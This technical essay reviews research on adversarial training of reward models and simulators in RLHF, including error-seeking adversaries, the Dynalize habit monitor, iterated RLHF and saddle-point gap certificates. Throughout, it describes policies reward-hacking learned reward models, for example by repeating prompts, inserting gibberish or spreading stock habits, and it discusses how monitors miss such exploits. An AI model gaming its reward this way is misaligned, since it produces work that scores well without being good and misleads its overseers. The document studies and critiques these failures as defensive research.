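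Dann and colleagues prove that if a no-regret learner updates the simulator on the states each new adversarial policy visits, the average gap is at most a constant times √(L + regret per round), where L is the prediction loss of the best fixed simulator. L is the sum of that simulator's misfit (a KL divergence from the real dynamics) and the environment's own randomness, so in a random environment the bound stays above zero even if the simulator is perfect.

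Another theorem shows that, for any policy, the gap is at most a constant times the discounted sum of the simulator's one-step errors along the policy's path. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore look for the adversary by using the one-step error as its reward. The result is only an upper bound, although Dann and colleagues call it a duality. Errors that raise a policy's simulated return can cancel errors that lower it, leaving no gap even when the total error is large.

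The paper also proves convergence for a version of the game in which the adversary picks a distribution over state-action pairs, with a KL penalty for departing from a fixed one. If both players are no-regret learners, their average choices approach a saddle point. The paper does not prove that its own sampling rule, which picks pairs in proportion to their estimated error, is no-regret. The result also applies to the average of all the trained simulators, which a single network of the same size usually cannot represent.

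In five simulated control tasks, the initial data contained few examples of difficult events such as contact with the ground. Error-seeking data collection reduced the prediction error in the regions where these events occur by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, the error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison simulator never received the new samples, so these figures mainly measure the value of collecting data in those regions.

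A fairer test gave both methods a million steps of real experience and then trained a new policy entirely in simulation. The error-seeking method led to nearly optimal policies on all four tasks, while the alternative, which collected its data with a policy trained for reward, failed on three. In this test the error-seeking policy also received some of the task reward, because a policy rewarded only for finding errors might spend its time on how a robot tumbles after it has fallen over.

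### From simulators to human preferences

Some of the theory applies directly to rewards. If the environment returns a numerical reward at every sampled step, the bounds hold with |r_true − r̂| added to the one-step error. If the dynamics are known, the search is even simpler, because return is linear in the reward. r̂ most overestimates the return of a policy that is optimal for the reward r̂ − r_true, and most underestimates the return of one that is optimal for r_true − r̂.

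With human preferences nobody can compute either difference. Dann and colleagues carry the game over by analogy, without a separate theorem, and identify it with the loop that developers already use:

1. Fit the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
2. Train a policy to maximise the learned reward.
3. Show people the policy's responses next to others and record which they prefer.
4. Add these comparisons to the data and return to step 1.

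They describe the minimax problem as "arguably the formal objective function" of this process. But the game requires the policy for which r̂ is most inaccurate, while step 2 produces the policy with the highest reward under r̂, and the two can differ.

Suppose four responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 2, and the first reward model scores them 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 0. The policy moves to the third response, people reject it, and the new reward model scores it 0. The policy then moves to the first response, which the model already scores correctly, and the loop settles there. Nobody labels the fourth response, which is the best one, so the model still underrates it by 2. The loop has removed the over-optimisation, since the policy's score is now correct, but the policy gets a true reward of 1 when it could get 2. In terms of the earlier inequality, r̂ is accurate for π̂ but not for π*.

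Real policies are random, so they would occasionally produce the fourth response, though perhaps too rarely for anyone to label it. A developer can also look for underrated responses, for instance by choosing comparisons where the reward is most uncertain, as OPRIDE does.

### Searching for errors with other models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate language model, the adversary, to find the reward model's errors. The adversary attacks one reward model, R₁, and its training also uses a second, R₂. It receives a reward of R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁ scores its response above the initial policy's average, and a lower reward otherwise. With λ between 8 and 12, this strongly favors responses to which R₂ gives very low scores.

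The researchers keep only responses with unusually high disagreement and pair each with an ordinary response from the initial policy. They label the ordinary response as better without human review. They then add about 1,000 such pairs to the human data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack the new model.

The attacks exposed crude errors. A 27-billion-parameter reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter model rewarded text without punctuation. Policies trained on the corrected reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the test with a gold model, these policies' best score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was protection against training too long. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.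 Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the pairs being too similar.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use neither new labels nor a second reward model. Their method, SAVE, repeats these steps throughout policy training:

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt and score them with the current reward model.
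2. Compare each score with an anchor V(x), which predicts the policy's average score on that prompt.
3. Discard responses whose scores are close to the anchor. In the experiments the required distance starts at about 1.1 and reaches zero halfway through training.
4. Update the reward model so that the responses above the anchor, as a group, move further above it and those below move further down. Then refit the anchor.
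5. Update the policy using the new scores.

The paper writes this as a minimax problem, in which the reward model minimises the loss from step 4 and the anchor's prediction error, and the policy maximises the same quantity minus a KL penalty. An ordinary policy update, which only aims at higher reward, also raises this objective if three conditions hold:

- the update increases the mean squared error of the learned reward on the policy's responses;
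- the reward model's loss rises at least in proportion to that error;
- the KL penalty does not rise enough to cancel the effect.

The lemma follows almost immediately from its conditions, so its value depends on whether they are realistic. The second condition is doubtful because the loss is computed from the model's own scores, not the true reward. Suppose a worthless response is the only one above the anchor, by 2 points. Its term in the loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13. If the model overrates it by another point, the term falls to 0.05. The loss therefore falls as the error grows, and the next update will raise the score further.

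SAVE slightly improved a 3-billion-parameter reward model that was already good. The table gives the reward model's average accuracy over six benchmarks, with a 4-billion-parameter policy supplying the responses.

| Further training of the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| More training on fixed preference data | 76.4 |
| Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses | 76.1 |
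| SAVE, policy frozen | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 77.3 |

The best evidence that the game helps is the 0.8-point difference between the last two rows, which only the adapting policy can explain. However, about two thirds of that difference comes from one benchmark, and the difference was only 0.3 points with a weaker policy. A policy trained with SAVE won 53.3 per cent of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 51.7 per cent with a fixed reward model. Another language model judged these comparisons, so the experiments do not show whether people would prefer the new policy. Training with SAVE took 29 hours instead of 26.

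### Who measures the error

In the simulator game, real transitions correct mistaken estimates of the simulator's error. If the critic wrongly flags a state as one where the simulator is inaccurate, the adversary goes there and collects real transitions, which show that the simulator was right. No such check exists for human preferences, because people, reward models and judges all provide only estimates of the true reward, and each kind of estimate can be systematically biased.

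Bukharin and colleagues' tests show how much the measured success rate of attacks depends on the judge. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each judge considered successful, meaning the judge preferred the response that the reward model scored lower.

| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 |
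| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 |

A developer who relied on Llama 405B would have thought the 70-billion-parameter model fairly robust. Disagreement between reward models is no more reliable. Its correlation with the gold score was only −0.05 on the initial policy's responses, and reached −0.70 only on the adversary's responses. Disagreement also doesn't reveal errors that both models share, because the adversary earns nothing for a response that they both overrate.

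That table uses people's judgments as the reference. If people favour long answers, as in the earlier example, their labels on the policy's longest answers will confirm the error, and the next policy will write even longer ones. Using expert labellers does not remove the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) cites a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly with one another about language models' responses, even with a shared rubric.

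Their own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and may describe one undesirable habit that the reward model seems to encourage, which is then added to a list. A smaller model checks every new response for the listed habits, and Dynalize subtracts 0.5 points from the response's score for each one found. Dynalize also removes habits from the list when they no longer appear.

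The researchers tested this on clinical counselling and story writing, using outside benchmarks to measure quality.

| Task and method | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60 per cent of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, the "Okay" habit grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered it. The method therefore depends on a monitor detecting a habit after it has started to spread, and the monitor would miss a habit that looked like good work. Dynalize's scores also fell somewhat from their peak.

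The estimate is easier to trust when a task has a reference answer. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and reward model together on such tasks. It combines the precision of rule-based checks with the flexibility of a learned model and outperforms either kind of reward used alone, but it needs an external language model to update its reward model.

### Whether repeated rounds converge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the four-step loop for four rounds on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive at that distance. Most methods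 gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in all of them.

Training each reward model on all the labels so far worked best. Training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also clearly beat the first round, so the improvement did not come just from having more data. The advantage of using all the labels fits the earlier point about cycling, since an old exploit may earn high reward again once the reward model stops training on the labels that exposed it.

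The starting point of each new policy also mattered. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the initial policy in every round. When they continued from the previous policy, it failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its mean gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. SAVE reported a similar result. A fresh policy trained on the final reward model won 54.2 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, about a point more than the policy that had trained alongside the reward model.

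Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer succeeded. Their method had converged against only one adversary, which started from one language model and relied on one measure of disagreement. Baldo and colleagues similarly retrained their reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found, but a policy trained on the new model still learned to exploit it.

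## Checking that a solution is robust

Training ends with a policy π̂ and, in most of these methods, a reward r̂ that the adversary chose last. The training scores don't show how close this pair is to a solution, because each player's score depends on the other's latest move. Two further calculations do:

- L = min over r in R of J(π̂, r), the worst-case return of the final policy
- U = max over π of J(π, r̂), the best return that any policy gets under the final reward

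L cannot exceed the max-min value, because π̂ is only one of the available policies. U cannot be below the min-max value, because r̂ is only one of the available rewards. Therefore

L ≤ max-min value ≤ min-max value ≤ U,

and the policy's worst-case return is within U − L of the best possible. Fomin and Gasnikov (2026), in *Saddle-Point Problems with a Low-Dimensional Block Do Not Need Accurate Inner Solves*, call U − L the saddle-point gap and use it to bound both players' losses. If the objective includes a baseline or a KL penalty, both L and U must include it.

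In the three-response example, where the adversary may average r₁ and r₂, the value of the game is 0.5.

| Final policy | Final reward | L | U | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally often | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always A | (1, 0, 0.4) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always A | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B equally often | (1, 0, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the policy is a best response to the reward, so the run would look successful under ordinary reinforcement learning, and the problem shows up only in L. In the last row, the policy is already optimal and the whole gap comes from the reward. Every reward gives a valid upper bound, so a developer can keep the lowest U found in any run and compare all candidate policies with it.

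### How weak searches hide the gap

To compute L, the developer has to find the worst reward for π̂, and to compute U, they have to find the best policy for r̂. If the search misses the worst reward, L comes out too high, and if reinforcement learning stops short of the best policy, U comes out too low. Both errors make the gap look smaller than it is. A large measured gap therefore indicates a real problem unless it comes from sampling error, but a small one may only mean that the searches failed.

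Sampling can have the same effect. For a one-step task with a KL penalty, U is the average of τ log Z_r(x) over prompts. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response with reward 1, the true U is 0.31, but a sample that misses this response gives an estimate of 0.

Gradient searches can also get stuck where they start. Suppose the reward network from the earlier example, which outputs (cos θ, sin θ, 0.4), ended training at θ = 0 with a policy that always gives A. The policy's return is cos θ, which has zero slope at θ = 0, so a gradient search for the worst reward never moves. The developer measures L = U = 1, and so no gap, although the true L is 0. A search started at 5 degrees would reach 90 degrees and reveal the gap of 1.

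In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020), Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues found this problem in generative adversarial networks, for which computing the exact gap is NP-hard. They add random noise to each network's parameters before searching for its best response. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) uses less computation by picking the most damaging opponent from snapshots saved during training. Sidheekh and colleagues object that training may never have produced the worst opponent.

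In games with a known answer, we can measure how much a learned opponent misses. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained agents with search and reinforcement learning to exploit fixed players. In a large poker game, their method found 98.9 per cent of the possible gain against a player who acted at random, but only 69 per cent against one who always called. An older method built on poker heuristics found 64.6 per cent against the random player and 99.1 per cent against the caller. The better of the two results was close to the full gain against each player, which is a good reason to run several different searches and keep the most damaging reward.

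A strong opponent is a poor substitute for one trained to exploit the player being tested. In a small poker game, a strong opponent won 1.44 chips from a trained agent, summed over both seats, while an opponent trained to exploit that agent won 4.46. Scoring a policy with one independent reward model can likewise miss most of how badly it could do in the worst case. Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training it takes to exploit an agent, to distinguish weaknesses that are hard to find from those any opponent would find.

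The theory allows for such errors but doesn't remove them. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) assumes an exact solver for its inner problem, and any average error of an approximate solver adds to the bound. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) relates the gap to the policy's shortfall, with an extra term for what the method's linear functions cannot represent. The method of Fomin and Gasnikov avoids the problem by keeping a valid bound on each side throughout, so stopping an inner search early slows the method but never makes the certificate wrong. It suits an adversary with few variables, such as weights on user groups. But it requires the other player's loss to be smooth and strongly convex, and a policy network's loss is not.

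Without convexity, the gap between L and U may remain even if both searches are perfect. With the same reward network, L is at most 0.5 and U is at least 0.71. The developer can close this gap after training by averaging the outputs of the networks at 0 and 90 degrees, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and U = 0.5. The new U is still a valid upper bound on the max-min value because averaging rewards doesn't change any policy's worst case.

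### Testing whether the true reward is in the set

L guarantees nothing if the true reward lies outside R. The most direct test is to show people the final policy's responses next to the baseline's. Suppose every reward in R implies that people will prefer the policy's response at least 55 per cent of the time, but they prefer it in only 180 of 400 comparisons, or 45 per cent, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Then either the true reward is outside R or people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. A good result would be weaker evidence that the true reward is in R, since rewards outside R may also favour the policy.

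Labels held back from the original dataset are a weaker test than new labels, because they cover the same kind of responses that the reward model learned from. Some of the new labels should come from different annotators who have time to read carefully, because the original annotators would repeat their biases.

A less expensive check uses a stronger reward model. Wang and colleagues scored a small sample of the initial policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold model, and used the average disagreement to choose a starting value for the size of their reward set. A developer can repeat the measurement on the final policy's responses to see whether the disagreement is still within the set's size.

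The second measurement is necessary because the first says little about a policy that has moved far. If h is the size of the proxy's error on a response and π₀ is the initial policy, then for every λ > 0,

E_π[h] ≤ ( KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[ exp(λh) ] ) / λ.

Suppose the error is 0.1 on nearly all of the initial policy's responses but 5 on one in a million. For a policy at a divergence of 1 nat, the best choice of λ gives an upper bound of 0.57 on the average error. At 32 nats, roughly where the best policy of Wang and colleagues peaked, the bound is 5, which is no better than assuming the largest error everywhere.

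Another test adds features that the training reward left out. When Liu, Sun and Zheng added the political cost of lockdowns in the Pandemic task, the linear max-min policy's worst-case return became negative. The worst-case reward put a weight of 0.97 on that cost, far more than on any other feature. The general max-min policy's score did not change, because it incurred no political cost.

When no list of features is available, a developer can sample rewards at random. For the Tomato task, Liu, Sun and Zheng added noise to the proxy and kept 20 versions that still had the required correlation with it. The max-min policy had the highest average return over these rewards. But the researchers used the original proxy for state-action pairs missing from the reference data, so they assumed it was right where nobody had checked it. Twenty random rewards are also unlikely to include one close to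 the worst case.

### Testing coverage

Coverage can fail even when every reward in the set fits the data well. In a small environment, a developer can count how often the policy visits state-action pairs that are missing from the data. Liu, Sun and Zheng did this in the Tomato environment, comparing policies with 1,000 trajectories from the reference policy. Missing pairs made up 0.025 per cent of the original ORPO policy's visits and 0.001 per cent of the max-min policy's. In Traffic, they found none for the max-min policy in 200 trajectories. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is still consistent with up to about 1.5 per cent of trajectories containing one.

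Automatic detectors are less reliable. In Pandemic and Glucose, the classifier flagged no unvisited pairs for any policy, and Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones. It probably did in Pandemic, where their estimate of ORPO's worst-case return, −5.3 million standard deviations, implies that the policy visits its pairs on average about 55 trillion times as often as the reference policy does. No realistic dataset would contain pairs that the reference policy visits so rarely.

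A result from Wang and colleagues translates coverage into lost return. For one prompt, let μ(y) be the frequency of response y in the data, and let the reward set contain every reward whose average error on the data is at most ε. The worst-case return is then exactly

J(π, r̂) − ε · max over y of π(y)/μ(y),

because the adversary does most damage by putting all the error on one response. With ε = 0.05, a policy that matches the data loses 0.05. A policy that gives half its probability to a response making up 1 per cent of the data loses 2.5.

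Long responses from a language model almost never repeat, so counting exact matches is useless. The developer can instead compare each response's probability under the trained and reference policies. The KL divergence can be small even when a few of these probability ratios are enormous, so the developer should check the largest ratios as well. With linear rewards, the uncertainty penalty of Zhu and colleagues shows which feature directions the comparisons did not test.

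### Signs of failure

If the trained policy barely differs from the reference, the certificate can help find the cause. Suppose the score is a policy's worst-case advantage over the reference. If U is close to zero, no policy can do much better than the reference against this reward set, so the developer needs a smaller set or more data. If L is close to zero but U is 0.3, training may have missed a better policy.

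An overly cautious policy can still move far from the reference policy. When the adversary's budget δ is large enough, the minimax-regret policy of Wang and colleagues gives each of n responses the probability 1/n + (r̂ᵢ − r̄)/δ, where r̂ᵢ is the response's learned reward and r̄ is the average learned reward. With learned rewards of (1, 0.8, 0) and δ = 10, the probabilities are (0.37, 0.35, 0.27), which is nearly uniform. In their experiments, training for worst-case return improved the gold reward less than PPO did, even though the policy moved further from its starting point. Measuring KL divergence alone would not have been enough to detect the excess caution.

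If no person would endorse the worst-case reward, that suggests the set of reward functions is too broad. A developer can take pairs of behaviours that the worst-case reward ranks far apart and ask people whether they agree with the ranking. If they don't, adding their answers to the data shrinks the set.

With a linear reward, the developer can also read the adversary's weights, though these may be unstable. While the linear max-min policy was training in Traffic, the largest weight was on acceleration and the weight on the distance between cars stayed near zero. In the evaluation after training, the largest weight was on distance. In Pandemic the weights were still oscillating after 260 epochs, so the reward at any one moment did not reliably show the policy's weaknesses.

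Results that vary sharply with the size of the set suggest that training has failed. In Tomato, where the reference policy's true reward is 5.96, the max-min policy earned 6.65 at an assumed correlation of ρ = 0.6 and 0.16 at ρ = 0.7. It helps to evaluate each policy at the values of ρ used to train the others, as Liu, Sun and Zheng did. The table shows the estimated worst-case returns in Traffic.

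| Trained at | Evaluated at ρ = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.3 | −2,795 | −268 | −82 | −22 |
| ρ = 0.5 | −77,100 | −19,500 | −6,168 | −1,350 |
| ρ = 0.9 | −301,000 | −95,100 | −27,300 | −9,330 |

If training had solved each problem, the policy trained at ρ = 0.9 would have the best worst case at ρ = 0.9. The policy trained at ρ = 0.3 has a far better one, so training at 0.9 failed to find a much better solution. Liu, Sun and Zheng take these results as a reason to train at moderate correlations, but failed optimisation would explain them equally well.

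The estimates also look unreliable. For a fixed policy, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the penalty factor √(1 − ρ²) by only 4 per cent, and the proxy term adds less than 1. Yet the first policy's estimate changes from −2,795 to −268, and the formula cannot produce both numbers from the same measurement of the policy's behaviour.

### When cautious training precedes online training

The tests apply to one particular policy, and further training can undo what they established. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative training on fixed data led to more reward hacking once online training began. The experiment had four steps:

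1. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the preference dataset UltraFeedback with DPO. The versions differed in the strength β of the pull towards the reference policy, which was 0.310, 1.000 or 2.379.
2. They trained three reward models of 1.7 billion parameters each on resampled versions of the same data.
3. They trained each policy online to maximise the average score of the three reward models on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with a penalty for leaving its DPO starting point.
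4. They measured the true reward as the share of correct final answers, which training never used.

Their measure of damage divides the proxy score and the accuracy each by its starting value, subtracts the scaled accuracy from the scaled proxy score, and adds up the positive differences over the run.

| β | Damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
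| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The paper reports a perfect rank correlation with p below 0.05. But the correlation is based on three values, which have only six possible orders, so a perfect increase would occur by chance one time in six. The paper gives no error bars, although the protocol it proposes specifies at least three random seeds. It also fits a three-parameter curve to the three points and derives a "safe" limit of β = 1.08. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that such a fit is exact by construction.

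The damage measure has a more serious problem. It adds a constant of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to the starting accuracy to avoid dividing by zero. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million, most likely because the first batch had no correct answers. A later accuracy of 36 per cent divided by this constant is about 3 million. Any later batch with a correct answer would then add nothing to the damage, however much the policy was exploiting the reward models. The least conservative policy's low damage score may therefore be an artefact.

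Sahoo and colleagues explain the result by arguing that conservative training makes the policy less random, so its responses become less varied and fall where the reward models disagree, and online training then exploits the disagreement. Disagreement did rise with β, but the other measurements give this explanation little support. The policies' entropies were almost identical, between 0.81 and 0.82. The most conservative policy's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the others', not further away, and its entropy rose slightly during online training. The proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with β, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support. The strength of the online penalty also depended on β, so the experiment did not vary offline conservatism alone.

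This result would not contradict the theory of pessimism even if it were well established. The theorems for fixed data bound the shortfall of the policy that offline training returns. They don't cover a second stage that optimises a different reward, which here is an average of three models that ignores their disagreement.

Caution in offline training could backfire. Suppose a bad response has probability 9 per cent after cautious offline training and 0.1 per cent after stronger training on data that correctly marked it as bad. If the online reward overrates the response by 3 and the KL penalty has strength 1, online training multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20. Its probability then rises to 66 per cent after cautious offline training, but only to 2 per cent after stronger training. If the offline data had never tested the response, stronger offline training might have raised its probability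 by accident, and caution would have helped. Whether caution helps therefore depends on whether the offline data cover the errors that online training later exploits.

Other experiments give some support to starting from a cautious policy. In 2025, Wolf and colleagues repeatedly retrained a reward model and found that returning to the initial policy in each round was more reliable than continuing from a policy that had already over-optimised. They did not vary how conservative the offline training was, so their experiments do not test the paradox directly. A direct test would need several seeds per setting, the same online penalty for every policy, and plots of accuracy that is not divided by its starting value.
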